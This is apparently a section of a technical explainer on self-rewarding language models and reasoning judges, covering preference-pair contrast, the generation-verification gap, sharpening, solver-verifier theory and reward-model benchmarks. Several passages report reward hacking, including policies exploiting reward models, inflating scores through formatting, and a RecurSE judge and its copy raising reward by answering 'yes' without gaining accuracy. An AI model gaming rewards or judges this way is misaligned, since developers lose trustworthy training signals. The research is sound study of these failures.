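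### When the best and worst responses grow alike

Even with a sound judge, improvement depends on having responses that differ in quality. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model to imitate 11,254 responses with full marks, it did no better than the baseline. The gains came from training on pairs of better and worse responses, from which the model also learns what to avoid.

Such pairs become harder to find as a policy improves, because its worst response to a prompt improves along with its best. Preference training also tends to make a model's responses less varied. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in quality between preferred and rejected responses over four rounds of self-rewarding with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The gap, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size.

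The effect on training follows from the gradient of the DPO loss, the direction in which an update changes the parameters:

∇loss = −β [1 − σ(z)] × [∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x)]

The symbols are the same as in the DPO loss, and z is the implied reward of the preferred response y₁ minus that of the rejected response y₂. The factor 1 − σ(z) scales the step, and the last bracket gives its direction, towards y₁ and away from y₂.

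If y₁ is "2 hours 25 minutes" and y₂ is "The journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes", changes that make one more likely mostly make the other more likely too, so the two terms nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses, so the update approaches zero as that distance does.

In their own experiment, the signal weakened but did not disappear. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate still rose in every round, from 11.0 to 15.7, 17.1 and 19.7 per cent, although scores on two other tests slipped in the last round. *CREAM* emphasises a second problem with similar pairs. When two responses are about equally good, noise in the judge's scores decides which one wins, and DPO treats that result as a real preference. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) likewise reports that pairs from a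 single policy tend to be alike in style and meaning, which makes updates weak on average and very noisy.

Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap by taking the two responses from different stages of training. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the original model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. Its own best response becomes the preferred one. The original model's worst response becomes the rejected one, unless the current model has written something worse. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
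2. The future model writes seven more responses, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the preferred response from the first phase, it takes that place, while the rejected response stays the same. The current model then trains on the improved pairs, and the temporary model has done its job.

Each round of Wang and colleagues' method trains two models, so they compared two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 29.4 per cent with their method and 19.7 per cent with ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the benefit came from the old rejected responses. Using those without the future model gave a win rate of 29.1 per cent after four rounds.

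The advantage was much smaller for a 70-billion-parameter model, at 33.7 against 32.9 per cent, or 38.7 against 35.6 per cent after correcting for length. This may be because the larger model's responses stay more varied, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

Temporal Self-Rewarding gives the model clearer contrasts but doesn't make its judgements more accurate. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with scores from a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, both this method and ordinary self-rewarding improved. They also note that the method amplifies the gains from self-rewarding, so it stops working if there are none.

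## Why repeated self-judging stops bringing gains

Yuan and colleagues expected the gains from self-rewarding to level off, but benchmark scores alone cannot show why they do. The scores reflect both the judge's contribution and side effects of training, such as longer answers or tidier formatting. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by measuring, before any training, how much a model's answers improve when it uses its own verdicts to select among them.

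### The generation-verification gap

Let J(f) be the average quality of the responses that model f writes. In mathematics, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so J(f) is the model's accuracy. A judge g scores each response, and a rule w turns the score into a weight. The weight can be 1 for responses to keep and 0 for the rest, or exp(score/β) in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Multiplying each response's probability by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a new distribution, f[w(g)]. The generation-verification gap is its average quality minus the original average:

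gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Song and colleagues give three conditions for a round of training to bring a gain. The responses to a prompt must vary in quality, because selecting among equally good responses achieves nothing. The judge's scores must help identify the better responses. The update must also be faithful, meaning that the trained model's responses are about as good as the selected ones. If they fall short by at most ε, the round improves quality by at least the gap minus ε.

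Take a model that is right half the time and a judge that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 45 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 69 per cent of the accepted answers are right. A faithful update brings the model to that level. The next round depends on how many of the new model's mistakes the judge accepts:

| Accuracy before selection | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after selection | Gap (points) |
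|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 40% | 69.2% | 19.2 |
| 69.2% | 40% | 83.5% | 14.3 |
| 69.2% | 80% | 71.7% | 2.5 |

Selection multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by the judge's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. If the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, each round multiplies the ratio by 2.25, and accuracy would approach 100 per cent if those rates held. If it accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones, the multiplier is only 1.125.

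The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, can rise like this even if the judge gets no worse. Training data keeps only the wrong answers that the judge accepts, so the new model's mistakes are mostly of that kind. In the extreme case, the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. After one faithful round, the model then writes only answers that the judge accepts, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 69 per cent.

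Real judges seem fairly close to this extreme. Song and colleagues had models judge each answer 64 times, and the larger models gave the same verdict almost every time for most answers. They also ran knockout tournaments in which a model compared answers two at a time. Each round generally added less than the one before, because the remaining wrong answers were ones the judge had already failed to spot.

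### What the first measurements found

The 2024 study covered models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All were base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The results for two models show how much the gap depends on the task:

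| Task | Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.5 |
| Trivia (Natural Questions) | Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Trivia (Natural Questions) | Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model, even in the better of two settings. Song and colleagues suggest that answering a trivia question and checking the answer both depend on whether the model learned the fact, so checking adds little.

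A model may be unable to check its own answers even when the task is easy to check in theory. Checking a finished Sudoku grid takes far less work than filling one in, but selecting among their own answers by self-judging gave almost no gains to the smaller models or to two of the large ones, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. It roughly tripled the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B. A possible reason for the weak results is that pretraining data contain many examples of people checking mathematics and few of people checking Sudoku grids, though Song and colleagues offered this explanation only after seeing the results.

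On school mathematics, the smallest models also showed no gap under nearly all judging methods. The gap in points did not grow steadily with model size, partly because better models leave fewer mistakes to remove. Song and colleagues therefore measured a relative gap, roughly the share of the possible improvement that selection achieves. When models scored answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose from 5.5 per cent for Qwen-1.5 7B to 15 per cent for Qwen-1.5 72B. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model writing the answers, because larger models' mistakes are harder to spot.

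Song and colleagues then ran the whole loop on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap on school mathematics fell nearly to zero in two or three rounds, at about the same speed in large and small models. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the same drop took four rounds. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged without written reasoning, using only the probability it gave to the word "Correct", the gap almost vanished after one round.

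After the first round, the two smaller models were more accurate than selection alone could explain. They had learned to put their answers in the format the test required, which raised their scores without improving their mathematics. Large first-round gains in other self-training experiments may have a similar cause.

### Loss of diversity

A model can become more accurate while losing the ability to solve some problems. Researchers detect this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is right. For example, a model might answer one question correctly 60 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy is 35 per cent, and its pass@10 is 83 per cent. If training makes it always right on the first question and always wrong on the second, accuracy rises to 50 per cent but pass@10 falls to 50 per cent.

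Song and colleagues found this pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model, where each round raised pass@k for small k and lowered it for large k. They suggest that the judge failed to recognise rare correct answers, so the model settled on wrong ones. Later rounds then have fewer correct answers to select from, because a judge can choose only among answers the model still writes.

To test the explanation, they replaced the model's own verdicts with true labels, and the loss of diversity disappeared. Repeated training on a model's own answers was therefore not enough to cause the loss in this experiment. The loss of diversity remained when the verdicts came from a stronger judge, the 72-billion-parameter model. On some questions, this judge also accepted wrong answers, and the trained model converged on them.

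### Later models and factual questions

These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on factual questions and found clear gaps between how well the models answered and how well they judged proposed answers. When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the altered ones.

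With those rates, one round of selection would raise accuracy from 50 to 87 per cent. That is probably too optimistic, because the researchers rather than the model supplied the wrong scores. A model may accept more of its own wrong answers, since it already treats them as plausible. This may also partly explain why the trivia results differ, since Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers.

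How often a fact appears in the training data also partly explains this. To control this frequency, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. This gap between recognising and producing answers usually closed with more training, then reopened when the models trained on unrelated facts, because their ability to produce the answers collapsed while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

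GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real facts. Both models were good at recognising and recalling daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index from recent years, which are widely published. With winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage, the gap between recognition and recall did not fully close for any year. A self-judging loop should therefore help most with facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not to recall.

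More reasoning did not close the gap. It barely changed overall accuracy, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. Changing facts caused another problem. After the researchers trained the open models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one, so they could not choose between the two when judging.

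Davidson and colleagues did not train models on the models' own verdicts, so their results show that recent models have something to gain but not how many rounds the gains would last. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review the literature in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and conclude that most autonomous self-improvement loops saturate quickly, and that even the most sophisticated systems still rely on outside benchmarks. Much of their evidence for quick saturation comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024 in which models revised their own answers, so it is weak evidence about the judges of 2026.

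### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a model might improve without any outside feedback. In their account, self-training concentrates probability on responses that the model already rates highly, which they call sharpening. Their theory covers any such rating in principle, but their main results use the simplest one, the log-probability that the starting model gives to a response:

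r(y|x) = log π₀(y|x)

A model needs training to find its own most probable response because searching all possible responses can be intractable, even though calculating the probability of any given one is easy. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step, can miss the most probable response because a likely opening can lead only to unlikely endings.

With this reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained policy is proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β. A smaller β gives a sharper distribution, as this example with three possible responses shows:

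| Response | Starting probability | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 52% | 81% |
| Second | 35% | 35% | 19% |
| Third | 25% | 13% | 0.5% |

Sharpening raises accuracy from 40 per cent towards 100 if the first response is correct, but eventually lowers it towards zero if the second is correct. It therefore helps on questions where the model's most probable response is right and hurts on the others, which would also reduce pass@k for large k. Once nearly all the probability is on one response, further training changes little.

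Sharpening also depends on coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to its best response. If that probability is one in a thousand, the response turns up about once in a thousand attempts. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities, the number of samples must grow with the average of 1/π₀(y*|x), where π₀ is the starting model and y* is its most probable response to prompt x. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this limit, but only under extra assumptions about the structure of the model.

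They tested the idea by sampling up to 50 responses to each question and keeping the most probable one. This beat ordinary random sampling for every combination of model and task, and greedy decoding for many of them. Most of the gains came from the first 10 or 20 samples. In some cases, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide or because the method favoured short responses that left out the reasoning.

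With 50 attempts, the models got most questions right at least once. Guessing explains some of this on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks, but it is less likely to explain it on mathematics problems with open numerical answers. On those problems, the models could often produce a right answer but could not reliably identify it.

Training on the selected responses made some of the gain permanent. Compared with its greedy answers before training, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini was more accurate by 19 per cent in relative terms on MATH, 12 per cent on a set of logic questions and 2 per cent on GSM8K. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best version saved during each run.

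### Solver-verifier dynamics

Huang and colleagues analysed a single round of self-training. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, proposed equations for the whole course of training. They call the model a solver when it answers directly and a verifier when it selects the best of several answers. Uₛ is the solver's uncertainty, the average negative log-probability of its answers, and Uᵥ is the same measure for the selected answers. Lower uncertainty counts as greater ability. Both fall at a rate that depends on the gap between them:

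dUₛ/dt = −αE and dUᵥ/dt = −βE, where E ≈ k(Uₛ − Uᵥ) − b

The constants α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, respectively (β is not the KL penalty here), while k and b describe how strongly the gap between them drives training. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up with the verifier. The gap then shrinks exponentially towards b/k, which may be above zero, and both abilities level off.

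The equations also show what it would take to keep the loop going. If b is zero, the solver's total improvement is:

(starting gap) / (1 − β/α)

If the verifier doesn't improve, the solver's total gain equals the starting gap between them. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver gains twice the starting gap, and at nine-tenths of the speed it gains ten times as much. If both improved equally fast, the gap would never close. How far self-improvement can go therefore depends on how much better a policy gets at judging as it gets better at solving. The theory assumes that judging improves more slowly, so it describes saturation but does not prove that saturation must happen.

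Sun and colleagues trained small models on their own selected answers for ten epochs, or passes through the questions. They also ran versions in which the models could learn from a limited number of answers by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The table gives accuracy on the training questions:

| Model and task | Start | Own judgements only | With DeepSeek-V3 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
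| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

Self-training brings large gains, although some may not carry over to new questions and some may again come from better formatting. Adding DeepSeek-V3's answers helped most on MATH, where it was well ahead of the small models. Its answers made little difference on GSM8K, where it scored 91 per cent, only slightly more than the small models reached by themselves. It also mattered little whether the answers were added early, late or evenly throughout the run.

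Exponential curves accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty. That is only modest support for the theory, because many processes that level off look exponential over ten points. Uncertainty is also a weak measure, because a drop in it counts as improvement in the equations even when the model has become more certain of a wrong answer.

In a comparison of three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, the one already trained with reinforcement learning gained least from self-training. Self-training may therefore improve finished chatbots less than experiments on base models suggest.

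Training the verifier is the most direct way to make it improve faster. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compared models trained only to judge their own solutions with models trained only to produce answers. On six benchmarks, the judging-only models answered about as accurately as the others, sometimes more so, and with much shorter reasoning. Skill at judging can evidently carry over to solving, but a model can learn to judge correctness only if it has reliable verdicts to learn from.

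### Guarantees for repeated self-rewarding

The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* appears to contradict all this, because it guarantees that repeated rounds succeed. Its "judge" is the same log-probability that Huang and colleagues used, except that it comes from the current model and so changes every round. The guarantee limits how often the final model πT, after T rounds, gives its own favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that share of prompts is at most:

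1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

- n is the number of training examples in each round.
- κ₀ is the average of 1/π₀(y*|x), the same coverage measure as before. A large value means that the starting model is unsure of its favourite responses.
- c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its favourite response, for any prompt in any round.
- γ measures how far the favourite response stays ahead of the runner-up.

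The second term in the brackets reflects the starting model's influence and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 100, the sum in the brackets is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three. It never falls below 10, because the first term doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The experiments show the same pattern of quick early progress followed by a plateau.

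The formula's term for a bad start is more limited than it seems. Because c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

More importantly, the guarantee covers the model's confidence in its answers, not their correctness. A model that assigns a probability of 99 per cent to answer B, the wrong journey time, would satisfy it. The result shows that the loop can stabilise, but it supports a claim about quality only where the model's most probable responses are already good.

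### The no-new-information argument

A more general argument holds that a closed loop cannot improve indefinitely because no new information enters it. The argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a model's next state depends on the world only through its current state, the next state cannot contain more information about the world than the current one.

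*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this to self-training. If a model generates its own training data and nothing independent of it checks that data, the loop cannot systematically gain information. In practice, the loop tends to lose some, because finite samples miss rare cases and training is imperfect. The paper reports one such loop in which the judge's critiques looked plausible in every round while quality collapsed, and nothing inside the loop revealed the problem.

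The usual reply is that having information differs from being able to use it. The digits of a large number determine its prime factors, so factoring it adds no information in the theorem's sense, yet someone who needs the factors learns something useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power, citing AlphaZero and mathematicians who reason from axioms as examples. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an existing measure, predictive V-information, which counts only what an observer with given abilities can extract from data. Unlike ordinary information, it can increase when data is processed.

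The two positions are compatible. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) treats the theorem as a limit on what any amount of computation can extract, and holds that more computation can bring a system closer to that limit. In the sharpening example, raising the probability of the first response from 40 per cent to nearly 100 adds no information, because it uses only the starting model's own probabilities, but it more than doubles accuracy if that response is right.

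The theorem therefore does not explain why the gap closed after two or three rounds in the experiments. A model that gets a problem right in one attempt out of 50 is still well below its ceiling on that problem. It stops improving because its judge cannot distinguish the right attempt from the other 49, and a better judge could help it improve further without any new facts about the world.

AlphaZero is also a weaker example than it first appears, because the rules of the game gave it an independent check that a model relying on its own judgments lacks. Under the criterion for data synthesis, that check counts as an outside signal.

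How much a closed loop can achieve should then depend on the task. The answer to a Sudoku or a journey-time question follows from the question itself, so a model that checks its work carefully could in principle keep improving until it makes no mistakes. A model asked for the score of an obscure basketball game can at best recover what it partly retained from training. If it retained nothing about the game, self-judging won't help, and it has to look up the score.

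## Judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason before scoring

A self-judging loop stalls when its judge can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Letting the judge reason before it scores can improve it. A standard reward model converts a response directly into a number, without redoing its calculations. In 2025, several research groups instead trained language models to write an assessment before giving a verdict, and used reinforcement learning to make the verdicts more accurate. Such a judge is itself a policy whose actions are written judgments, and it needs its own reward.

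### Verifiers that check each step

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) is the immediate forerunner of these judges. Its simplest verifier is a language model that reads a solution and answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The probability it assigns to "Yes" is the score. A second version writes a step-by-step check before it answers.

One test problem shows how the reasoning verifier differs from a conventional reward model. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with three streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20 per cent off those two for taking both. The services cost $26 in total, so Tim saves $34. One proposed solution used $10 as the combined price of Hulu and Disney Plus, which made the discounted price $8 and the saving $42. The conventional reward model scored this solution 0.999 out of 1.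 The reasoning verifier recalculated the price of the pair as $16 and scored the solution 0.0015.

The correct labels came from problems with known answers. To get examples of good checking, the researchers showed a model each solution alongside a correct one, asked it to find any mistakes, and kept the checks that reached the right verdict. Without the correct solution to compare against, many of the kept checks would have contained bad reasoning, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. The researchers then trained the verifier to imitate these checks, without reinforcement learning and without showing it the correct solutions.

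Selecting answers with a 9-billion-parameter verifier, without training a policy, raised the share of GSM8K school problems solved by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro from 73 to 93.4 per cent. The verifier had trained only on school problems, but selecting answers with it also raised the share of harder MATH problems solved from 28 to 44.6 per cent.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

A judge trained by imitation learns to reason like its examples. With reinforcement learning, the judge can try several lines of reasoning, and training reinforces those that end in the right verdict. This requires a label to check each verdict against, but no examples of good reasoning. Three systems from 2025 took this approach, using labels from different sources.

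*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model with 27 billion parameters. The model writes its own principles for judging a prompt, criticises each response against them and then gives scores, so it can assess one response, a pair or a longer list. During training, it earns a reward when its scores agree with existing preference data about which response is best. In comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters, taking several judgments from DeepSeek-GRM improved results more than moving to a larger model.

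Meta trained J1 on synthetic pairs of responses in which the better one was known in advance, as in Self-Taught Evaluators. Some pairs contained chat responses, and others contained a right and a wrong answer to a math problem. Training rewarded the judge for picking the better response and for still picking it when the order was swapped, which discourages position bias. At its release, J1 outscored other trained judges of the same size.

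RM-R1 adapts its reasoning to the task. For a chat prompt it writes a rubric and applies it, while for a reasoning problem it first works out its own solution. Training also rewards it for matching preference labels. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data as a cleaned part of a public collection of 80,000 preference pairs, plus 8,000 pairs about code and 10,000 about mathematics. In that paper's tests, a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 matched people's preferences on 75.1 per cent of pairs in HelpSteer3, a set of human judgments. Qwen3-14B, a newer general-purpose model less than half the size, matched them on 74.1 per cent without special training as a judge.

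### Combining several judgments

A judge that reasons in words can reach different verdicts on the same response, so developers can sample several and combine them. Zhang and colleagues averaged the probability of "Yes" over K separate checks, usually 32:

score = (1/K) × [p₁(Yes) + p₂(Yes) + … + p_K(Yes)]

If three checks of the wrong journey time in answer B gave 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, the final score would be their average, 0.35. The third check missed the error, but the other two kept the average low. DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles for each judgment and then combines the judgments by voting. Adding a second reward model to rate the judgments gave better results than voting alone.

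Voting works only if the judge is right more often than not. If it is right about a particular response 70 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five judgments will be right 84 per cent of the time. With the same independence but only 40 per cent accuracy, the majority will be right 32 per cent of the time. On one MATH problem with a wrong solution, the average score over 32 checks was 0.438, so voting only narrowly favoured the right verdict. The errors also may not be independent. When Song and colleagues had larger models judge the same answer 64 times, most verdicts were identical, so voting would rarely change the result.

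### Benchmark scores and training results

A more accurate judge is clearly useful for selecting answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The researchers then had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

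The link between a reward model's score and the results it produced was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that the lowest-scoring models produced worse policies. But reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 and suited the policy's training set-up produced about equally good policies.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results than these. They had started from a different model than the policy, or were trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model, rather than download the reward model itself.

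Other studies found that a general benchmark is a poor guide to training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy trained with the largest scored best on a chat test that corrects for style, and its accuracy on competition mathematics was about 3 per cent higher than that of the policy trained with the smallest. The smallest reward model tended to push its policy towards longer answers. How easily a policy could exploit a reward model mattered more than the reward model's RewardBench score.

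Reward model benchmarks predict policy quality better when they resemble the policy's task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and tested the policies on cultural knowledge. The reward models' scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in results, while their scores on a cultural benchmark explained more than 60 per cent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of personal preferences predicts policy quality better than other benchmarks do.

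### Accurate but nearly flat rewards

Accuracy depends only on which response a reward model ranks higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give each of three answers to the journey-time question, and developers can choose between two reward models:

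| Answer | True quality | Accurate, nearly flat reward | Less accurate, more varied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2 hours 25 minutes" | 1 | 0.510 | 1.0 |
| "About two and a half hours" | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.1 |
| "2 hours 35 minutes" | 0 | 0.500 | 0.2 |

The nearly flat reward ranks all three pairs correctly, while the more varied one gets a pair wrong because it scores the wrong time above the rough estimate. If an update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(advantage) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the flat reward raises the probability of the best answer from 33.3 to 33.5 per cent and barely moves average quality from 0.50. The varied reward raises the probability of the best answer to 54 per cent and average quality to 0.65.

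Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The variance is over the responses the policy is likely to write, so a reward model can work well for one policy but give nearly the same reward to all the likely responses of another.

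Multiplying every reward by 100 would fix the problem in the example, so the researchers put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. GRPO's scaling of scores would also fix it, but it would magnify any noise in the scores.

In their experiments, a large reward model supplied the true reward for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. A version of this reward with the same rankings but smaller differences between scores raised true quality more slowly than several inaccurate reward models. One inaccurate model did better than the true reward for the first couple of epochs. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a measure that combined variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the one whose score differences were deliberately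 reduced, so the negative correlation is not a general rule.

A reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. The inaccurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and reward hacking could then lower true quality. In best-of-n selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice because only the ranking matters.

Some reward errors can speed up training. Suppose the best response deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1, and the policy starts out writing the mediocre response much more often than the best. Training first shifts nearly all the probability to the mediocre response, and the updates then become tiny, which delays learning the best one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that this delay can be arbitrarily long for a simplified policy with a single prompt. Wrongly giving the mediocre response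 a reward of −1 avoids the delay.

Shang and colleagues trained a small model to follow two instructions at once, giving partial credit of half the reward for each. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, but it learned both when it was rewarded only for following them together. In other cases, partial credit worked better. A rubric that adds up points also gives partial credit, so a policy can collect the easy points and stop improving.

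They also tried an accuracy score that ignores a ranking error when the wrongly favoured response gets less than the policy's average reward, because training would not reinforce that response. Across 13 reward models and four policies, this score usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version of accuracy had a correlation with training results as high as 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

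### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When a judge writes out its reasoning, developers can examine that reasoning as well as the verdict. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. One response offers comfort and practical advice in a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. A judge that prefers the first because of its bullet points reaches the right verdict, but a policy trained on its scores may learn to add bullet points instead of being kind.

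One study compared RRM-32B, a judge trained with reinforcement learning, with the general-purpose Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B matched human preferences 74.7 per cent of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1 per cent. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a policy with 8 billion parameters. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B. When RRM-32B reached the right verdict on HelpSteer3, its reasoning missed the main reason for that verdict 59 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

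Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can make its reasoning worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of correct verdicts with faulty reasoning rose from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. They also tried rewarding the model only when its verdict was correct and another language model found that its reasoning matched a reference explanation. With this reward, accuracy reached 76.3 per cent and the share of correct verdicts with faulty reasoning fell to 29.2 per cent.

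The policies trained with these judges had the following average scores over eight tests, from a starting score of 53.9:

| Training of the judge | 8-billion-parameter judge | 14-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Reward for the verdict | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasoning | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Reinforcement learning on verdicts improved or maintained the smaller judge's accuracy on all three benchmarks, but the policy trained with that judge was slightly worse. Across the judges in the study, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality was between 0.22 and 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A measure that required sound reasoning as well as correct verdicts had a correlation with policy quality above 0.92.

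That difference is striking, but it rests on only a few judges, several of them versions of the same model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided which judgments matched them in the benchmark, so "sound reasoning" partly means reasoning like Gemini's. The policies improved mostly on chat tests that language models grade. With the best judge, scores on mathematics, science and code fell slightly.

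### RecurSE: a judge and its copy

Judges trained on verdicts need correct labels, and the method in *R-Align* also needs reference explanations. In August 2026, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, removed both from the training reward. Their method, RecurSE, has a copy of the judge score the judge's reasoning:

1. The judge reads a prompt, a response and a rubric. It writes eight separate judgments, each with its reasoning and a yes or no for every criterion.
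2. A copy with the same weights reads each judgment and assesses whether the verdicts are right and the explanation is clear.
3. The copy's scores become the rewards. Judgments that score above the average of the eight become more likely.
4. The copy takes on the judge's new weights, and the process repeats.

At first, the copy also answered yes or no for each criterion, indicating whether the judge had assessed it correctly. The reward was the fraction of the copy's answers that were yes. Because the copy and the judge had the same weights, training that made the judge answer yes more often had the same effect on the copy, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73 per cent.

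Liu and colleagues fixed this by having the copy give each judgment a single score from 0 to 4, so that saying yes no longer directly raised the reward. The reward then rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy from 72 to 79 per cent, while the judge's share of yes verdicts stayed about level. The researchers don't claim that this rules out every shortcut.

The loop still needs people to decide when it should stop. The researchers built a validation set of 100 prompts with an average of 2.5 difficult criteria each. A language model proposed the correct verdicts and people checked them. These labels never enter the reward, but they show how well the judge and its copy are doing. The monitoring formula is:

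V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3

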